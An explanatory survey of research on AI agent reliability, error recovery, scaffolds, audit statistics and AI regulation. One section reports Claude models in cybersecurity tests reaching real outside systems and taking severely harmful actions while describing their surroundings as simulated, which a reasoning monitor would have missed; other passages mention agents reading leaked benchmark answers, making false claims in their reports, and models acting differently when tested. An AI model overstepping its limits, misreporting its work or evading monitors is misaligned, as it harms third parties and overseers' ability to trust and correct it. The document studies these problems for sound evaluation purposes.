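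An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete 6% of four-hour tasks if its failure rate is constant, and 20% if k = 0.6. But k = 0.6 predicts worse results on very short tasks. For 99% success, the tasks must be ones that take a person about three seconds, compared with just under a minute at a constant failure rate. A different curve fits the data about equally well and makes the 99% limit 20 times as long, so Ord calls such limits "deeply uncertain". Success rates measured near 50% are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do where users need 99%.

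The failure rate can fall as runs go on even if agents don't get better as they work. If some tasks have a higher chance of failure per minute than others, agents fail most of those early, and the remaining attempts are mostly at easier tasks. To find out whether agents recover from mistakes, researchers have to examine the steps within each run.

### How often agents repair their errors

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in computer-use tasks, such as editing documents, and 32.8% in web tasks. Half of the repairs took no more than two steps in computer-use tasks and three in web tasks, but the slowest took 78. On the computer-use tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%.

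Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error in a run. When they repaired only some errors, they completed 18.0%, no better than the 20.6% they completed when they repaired none. Easy tasks may lead to both more repairs and more successes, so the repairs may not account for the whole difference.

Small models seem to recover from errors much less often than larger ones. In tests for *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B later fixed 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it fixed every error in 14.2% of the runs that contained any. The tasks and the judge differed from those used for the larger models, so the comparison is rough.

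Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to learn why recovery fails. The original error typically came 18% of the way through a run. In 68 runs, evidence available to the agents contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. In one, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still approved the result. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false assumption behind it.

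Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agents would have repeated it. An AI model labelled these runs. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

### Twelve measures of reliability

The Princeton group based its measures for agents on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions and twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better.

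| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
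| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the ECE |
| | Discrimination | AUROC of the agent's stated confidence |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

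If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. (An early version of the formula scored every mixed result as 0, so consistency figures from the first preprint are too low.)

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier measure for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

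The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and can change bookings and issue refunds.

Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature set to 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers also gave each agent five paraphrases of each instruction, made its tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed the format of its data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

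### Uneven progress

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

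Better calibration did not always bring better discrimination. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than older ones at assigning higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate agent succeeds 80% of the time, but the AUROC of its confidence is only 0.54.

On the tracker, all 15 agents lost a larger share of their accuracy when instructions were paraphrased than when faults were injected into their tools. Twelve kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did when the wording changed. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of some tasks. The share of accuracy kept is also capped at 100%, so chance drops in accuracy count but chance gains don't.

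Faulty tasks distort these measures too. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong reference answers, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. Accuracy was much higher on these tasks than on the full set. Predictability and safety also improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. As in Sánchez's audit, faulty grading had made agents look more overconfident than they were.

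The group also found that agents could access some of GAIA's answers through a file in their working directory or copies online, and it closed these leaks for the final version.

The study covers ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in a tool's output. An agent could therefore score well on all the robustness measures and still be easy to hijack.

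### Would more capable agents be reliable anyway?

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is also perfectly calibrated if it always states 100% confidence. Separate work on reliability may therefore seem unnecessary if improving capability will also make agents reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but argue that it has little bearing on real ones. Two agents can each succeed 80% of the time, even if one always fails the same fifth of the tasks and the other fails a different fifth on every run. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second. Rabanser and colleagues also expect accuracy to stay well short of 100% on the tasks that matter, because researchers will keep designing harder tests as agents improve.

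The reliability measures depend on accuracy more than the researchers suggest. If an agent's chance of success on each task rises from 80% to 95%, its outcome consistency over many runs rises from about 0.36 to 0.81. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, even if the agent's confidence is no better at separating successes from failures. On the tracker, the six agents with the highest overall reliability are also the six most accurate, so their reliability scores partly reflect their capability.

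But greater capability has not been enough to make agents reliable so far. After the first version of the study, the researchers added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but reliability on τ-bench improved only slightly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, even though higher accuracy should have raised their reliability scores somewhat.

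A benchmark that agents have almost solved is a better test of the objection. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used CORE-Bench, in which an agent must reproduce a result from a published paper, given its code and data. They ran five OpenAI models five times each on 39 tasks. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, as we would expect if the objection were right, although five agents are a small sample.

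The agents passed 93% of their runs, but their average stated confidence was only 32.1%. Their stated confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones.

An agent's stated confidence fell as more of its commands produced error messages, but the number of these errors was unrelated to whether it succeeded. This is probably because agents can recover from errors. In a separate experiment, people reproduced papers with the help of an agent, which fully or partly resolved all but two of the 114 obstacles it met. If an agent fixes most of its errors, a high error count is a poor reason for low confidence in the result. On this evidence, a highly accurate agent may also be consistent, but its stated confidence isn't necessarily useful.

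### The model and its scaffold

A scaffold (also called a harness) is the software that turns a model into an agent. It runs the loop, provides the tools and manages what the model reads at each step. Nadgir and colleagues ran three models on CORE-Bench with different scaffolds. The last column covers Codex CLI for the OpenAI model and Claude Code for the two Anthropic models.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Model developer's scaffold |
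|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

CORE-Agent was by far the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 but the best for Opus 4.6. Chance can't explain a gap of 44 points, but the smaller gaps mean little because each task is worth 2.6 points and reasoning settings differed between some runs.

Scaffolds also changed how the models worked. With CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 got 56% of its answers by looking at a picture of a graph, compared with 1% in Codex CLI, where it mostly used the numbers. Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the original code, compared with 68% when they gave up on it and wrote their own.

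A scaffold can produce the failure by itself. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of 58 failed runs from one public collection, a content filter stopped the main agent and the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five parts of an agent's set-up: the information it receives, how it reasons, how strongly it is prompted to check its work, its time limit, and the size of its model. They tried all 432 combinations on four scientific tasks, with five runs each. In 42% of the pairings of set-up and task, some runs finished in time and others did not. Among runs that made a real attempt, differences between set-ups explained 46% of the variation in scores. The other 54% was variation between repeated runs of the same set-up, so a single run is a poor basis for choosing between two agents.

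Information affected the score most, more than model size did. More information also lowered costs and improved calibration. More time helped the largest model but lowered the average score of the two smaller ones, perhaps because they used the extra time to finish work that was already going wrong. For Claude Sonnet 5, however, time mattered more than information.

Stricter prompts asking agents to check their work raised the share of runs that compared the answer with some reference only from 19% to 22%. With a tool that scored the answer, this share roughly tripled and scores rose on every task. The tool used the correct solution, which a real user wouldn't have, so the gain shows what an ideal check could achieve.

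An agent can do worse than the model it runs on. In one task, the main models could answer 97% of a set of astronomy questions correctly on their own, but the agents also had access to an older specialist model with 67% accuracy. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged about 69% accuracy. The set-up may have encouraged this by supplying the specialist models, but the agents could have tested the specialist and rarely did so effectively.

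### Misjudging whether the surroundings are real

An agent can also be wrong about its situation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the models had many chances to notice.

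In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic then showed other copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies were much more likely to treat these results as signs of a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but it did so less often in the context of its task and its own earlier reasoning.

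Misjudging whether the system was real may not fully explain the error. Anthropic restarted the model from points within the run and made the signs of a real system clearer. The model then mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In several places, it wrote in its reasoning that the next step would work whether the surroundings were real or simulated.

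In July, Anthropic suggested that the models acted as they did because they believed they were in a simulation. It now considers that claim too strong, because it was based on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Its revised explanation is that the models pursued the task recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Two other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. It later recognised the error and stopped, but this was partly luck, because it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised targeting the company, the model went ahead much less often.

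Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. Because this was true in this test, the result is weak evidence of what they would do in a real system.

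A monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal the problem either, because none of its cybersecurity exercises had mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world while offering no permitted way to finish the task.

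## Auditing a model before and during use

In every audit, auditors run a limited number of tests and then have to infer how the model will behave in use, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. How much they can trust that inference depends on the number of tests, how closely they resemble use, and whether they were graded correctly.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each use, and that auditors run n independent tests from the same distribution as its use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a clean result would be surprising. The highest p for which it still has a 5% chance is the solution of

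(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, auditors who see no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is one in 1,000, so the model could still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

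The rule assumes independent tests, but many test sets don't meet this condition. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for instance, uses 7,725 queries, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. If 7,725 independent queries produced no failures, the bound would be about 0.04%. If the paraphrases of a query always succeed or fail together, there are only 309 independent tests, and the bound is about 1%.

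### When use differs from the tests

The density ratio w(x) shows what a distribution shift does to this bound. Write F(x) for the chance that the model fails on input x. If the shift changes only how common each input is, the failure rate in use is

E_P[ w(x) · F(x) ],

where P is the distribution of the tests. If w(x) is never greater than some number B, this average can't be greater than B · E_P[F(x)], which is B times the failure rate on the tests. After n clean tests, the bound on the failure rate in use is therefore about 3B/n.

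In the X-ray example, front-entry scans were 2.2 times as common at Stanford as at the NIH, and back-entry scans were less common. If nothing else differed, B would be 2.2, and 3,000 tests at the NIH without a failure would put an upper bound of 0.22% on the failure rate at Stanford. The failure rate at Stanford would be 2.2 times the rate at the NIH only if every failure were on a front-entry scan, which auditors who have seen no failures can't rule out.

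Like the correction to a test score, the bound fails if the model receives a kind of input that the tests never included, or if the right answers have changed.

An opponent can also make the bound useless. Suppose a model fails on only one input, which makes up a billionth of the test distribution. An opponent who sends only that input raises its density ratio to a billion, and the bound becomes 100%. Passing tests on ordinary inputs, however many, doesn't limit what such an opponent can do. Auditors therefore have to attack the model themselves, with attacks adapted to its defences, and their results cover only opponents no stronger than they are.

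### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only whether each test failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a safe answer 999 times in 1,000 will usually pass a single test, but its elicitation probability is 0.001.

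Small elicitation probabilities add up. If p_i is the elicitation probability of query i, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of one in 100,000, this comes to 63%.

Jones and colleagues use the most dangerous queries to forecast what will happen with more queries than they can test. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one query in n has a higher elicitation probability. Extreme value theory suggests that, for large n, each tenfold increase in n should divide −log Q(n) by roughly the same factor. Here is an example with invented numbers and a factor of 1.5.

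| Queries (n) | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who had tested 1,000 queries could estimate the first two rows and extend the pattern to the others. Jones and colleagues estimate the factor from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, including test sets of 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too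 low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the extreme ones, was too low 72% of the time.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each query and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether some query would elicit the behaviour more than half the time.

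The method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that people don't adapt their queries to the model. Jones and colleagues also never forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions a day. They expect the pattern to continue at that scale, but nobody can check this before release. A forecast from 1,000 queries is still much more informative than the rule of three, which could only put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate.

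*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model to make its rare failures easier to forecast. A model with predictable failures could still fail often, so developers would need to check both how often it fails and how predictably.

### Stating the claim

Auditors need a claim they can test, and "This agent is reliable" is too vague. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft for banks and their regulators, proposes that each claim cover one deployed agent and specify how much it does on its own, where it works, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. For example, a lender might claim that its agent gathers an applicant's records and fills in the application but waits for a person's approval before writing anything to the lender's system.

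An auditor can test each part of the claim. If the logs show that staff approve every request without looking, the claim about human approval is false. If the agent's password lets it take actions that aren't on the permitted list, the claim about its actions is false, even if it has never taken any of them.

A common mistake is to use evidence for one claim to support another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied whether agent rankings would survive a change in the tests. They measured this with a coefficient from 0 to 1, which is the share of the variation in results that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked:

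reliability = signal / (signal + noise).

On nine benchmarks, the coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents (a model and its scaffold) and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. These benchmarks can therefore help a company choose between finished agents, but they are a much weaker guide for a company choosing a model to put in its own scaffold. Scores were also less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, so a result that shows one agent is better than another may be poor evidence that the better agent's error rate is below a particular limit.

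### Getting access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that most outside assessments of leading AI companies use only public information and products. An outsider can test what a chatbot answers, but usually can't find out the exact conditions under which the developer ran its own tests, or whether it toned down or withheld bad results. Some developers give outsiders more access under private contracts, but can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

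Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should have access to much more information, including the model's internals, how the company trained it, records of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, so a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

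They also define four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know how much an audit relied on the company's word.

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all developers of leading models.
- Level 2 gives auditors more private information and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
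- Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

### Choosing the tests

With a fixed budget, auditors can run more tasks or run each task more times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how the two choices compare. Suppose that an agent's chance of success varies between tasks with variance τ², and that v is the average variance of a single attempt at a task. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the measured success rate is

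(τ² + v/N) / M.

For a fixed number of runs, auditors can estimate an agent's average success rate more precisely by testing more tasks than by repeating the same ones. Repeating tasks reduces only the error from variation between attempts at the same task (v/N), while adding tasks also reduces the error from differences between tasks (τ²). Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of all tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its overall success rate is 35%, τ² is 0.0675 and v is 0.16. If auditors use 500 runs to attempt 100 tasks five times each, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. If they attempt 500 tasks once each, it is 2.1 points. They still need repeated attempts to measure consistency, because a single attempt can't show whether the agent succeeds at a task every time.

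Repeating each task more often does not correct for a bad choice of tasks. If half the auditors' tasks were easy and half were hard, this agent would score about 50%, and more attempts would only make the auditors more confident in the wrong figure.

More tasks don't always help either. When the claim is about a model and not a complete agent, one source of noise is that some models happen to suit some scaffolds. Let V be the variance between models, W the variance from this matching, and s the number of scaffolds in the test. Even with infinitely many tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models can't exceed

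V / (V + W/s).

If V and W are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.89 with eight. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of their nine benchmarks by at most 0.097. The reliability of Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks and two scaffolds, would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Using a variety of benchmarks helped more. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, raises the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine in full costs more than $47,000, but they project that about 14 tasks from each would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144.

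A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so even well-chosen tests can give wrong results.

### Grading the results

A grader that misses failures weakens the bound from clean tests. If it catches a share g of failures, n tests with no detected failure limit the failure rate on the tests to about 3/(gn) and the rate in use to about 3B/(gn). With 3,000 tests, a B of 2.2 and a grader that catches 80% of failures, the bound on the rate in use is about 0.275%. Auditors also can't use a grader alone to confirm a failure rate of 0.1% if it wrongly rejects 1% of good answers.

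*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether passes recorded by two agent benchmarks were sound. Agents' Last Exam contains long professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks. The researchers reran each benchmark's grader on the saved work, traced the answers back to the agent's calculations, compared the agent's final report with what had happened, and checked whether five runs gave the same result.

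| Reason for rejecting a recorded pass | Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Terminal-Bench (180 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Grading the work again did not confirm the pass | 34 | 24 |
| Answer not traceable to real work | 31 | 19 |
| Serious false claim in the agent's report | 7 | 12 |
| Result changed over five runs | 20 | 68 |
| At least one of these | 65 | 104 |

Only 22.6% of passes on Agents' Last Exam and 42.2% on Terminal-Bench survived all four checks. The rest weren't necessarily wrong. Some tasks counted as unconfirmed because the researchers couldn't rerun their graders, although excluding those tasks raises the first figure only to 25.7%. An agent can also do honest work on a task it completes only some of the time.

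Some of the original grades were also wrong. When the researchers regraded the same work on Agents' Last Exam, two to nine of each model's recorded passes became failures, and one or two recorded failures became passes.

The check on where answers came from would usually miss a made-up number if the agent wrote a program to print it. Sediqin and colleagues tested the check by inserting the right answer into runs it had cleared. It caught 36 of 38 insertions when nothing in the run had produced the answer, but only 2 of 45 when a program that the agent had run printed it.

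Repeating an evaluation can give quite different results. On Agents' Last Exam, between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the model, moved between pass, partial credit and failure over five runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once, but only 12 every time. The share of tasks that changed result also varied between sets of runs with this model. It was 25% of the 87 tasks in one set, and 46% when the researchers ran 50 of those tasks again under the same configuration.

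Recorded passes also tended to be better than the repeats. Chance would produce this pattern, because some runs pass by luck that doesn't carry over to the repeats. If a developer publishes its best run, that result will be biased in the same way, but more strongly.

### Reporting and monitoring

An accurate audit report can still mislead readers if it leaves out the version, scaffold or kinds of task tested, because they may assume that an agent's pass covers their own use. Brundage and colleagues want every report to follow a standard structure that includes the scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. Under their proposal, the audited company could correct factual mistakes but not influence the conclusions. The board and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public might get a shortened version.

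Results also go out of date, in some cases within days or weeks. A developer can update a model without changing its name or telling customers, and a company can give its agent new tools. Hsu and colleagues propose that each claim come with a list of the changes that would invalidate it, the changes that would require only some new tests and the changes that would make no difference.

An update can improve a model in one setting and worsen it in another. Claude Opus 5.5 gave more consistent results than Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but less consistent results on Agents' Last Exam. A customer can check for unannounced updates by regularly running a fixed set of questions and comparing error rates or token probabilities. These are better to compare than exact texts, because even an unchanged model may word its answers differently each time.

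A fixed set of test questions can't show whether users have started asking different things, so someone also has to grade a random sample of real answers. A small sample can miss a real increase in errors. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a reviewer who checks 300 answers should expect six errors instead of three, which could easily be chance. With 3,000 answers, the reviewer should expect 60 instead of 30, which is very unlikely to be chance. A team that checks 300 answers a week would take ten weeks to check that many.

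Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts for monitoring as well. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among recent queries and act when it approaches a dangerous level, before the failure happens. The forecasts should also be more accurate than those made before release, because they would use real queries.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and for the most capable general models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose throughout their lifetime. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. The system must also resist errors, faults and attempts to manipulate it, including with adversarial inputs. For most uses on the Act's high-risk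 list, the developer can check its own compliance.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 15 was to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until 2 August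 2027 to comply.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for a system's other good properties. It asks organisations to show that a system is reliable, document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which it was developed, and keep monitoring it in use. It also recommends regular assessment by independent experts or by staff who didn't build the system.

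The United States has also asked leading developers for voluntary commitments. A presidential order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes as voluntary. The accord calls for internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

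On December 3, the White House announced dates for these steps. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce controls that, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance by that date.

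| | Applies to | Main duty | Outside auditor | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems | Suitable accuracy, robustness and security | Only in some cases | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The most capable general models | Evaluation, adversarial testing and incident reports | Not in the article itself | Yes |
| NIST framework | Any organisation | Measure reliability and document its limits | Recommended, or use separate staff | No |
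| US accord | Six companies | Controls, monitoring and board oversight | Hired by December 31, 2026 | No |

The two EU articles and the NIST framework don't set a maximum error rate, so developers and assessors have to decide what is good enough for each use. The US commitment is the most specific about outside auditors, but its December 31 deadline is for hiring an auditor, not for finishing an audit.

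### False assurance

An audit can do harm if people trust it too much. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the US accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow set of tests and get a favourable report. Customers might then take the report as approval of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do them, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

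An accurate audit can still create false assurance. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 10,000 decisions and a human reviewer catches 40 of them. An audit correctly finds that the system's error rate is below 1%, and the company decides it no longer needs the reviewer. The number of errors that get through then rises from 10 to 50 per 10,000 decisions.

Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and they want rules that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also call for an accreditation scheme and for a body that supervises auditors and can bar bad ones, similar to the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. (Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI models, so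 they have an interest in the outcome too.)

Their main reply is that without outside auditors, the public must rely on companies to check themselves, which has gone badly in other industries. That is a strong reason to have audits, but it doesn't make a weak audit better than none. If a company removes a safeguard because of a vague report, it may be worse off than if it had known that nobody had checked. This is less likely if the report gives a bound on the error rate, describes the conditions and safeguards it assumes, and lists the changes that would invalidate it. In the reviewer example, the auditors could have stated that their conclusion assumed a person would continue to check every decision.
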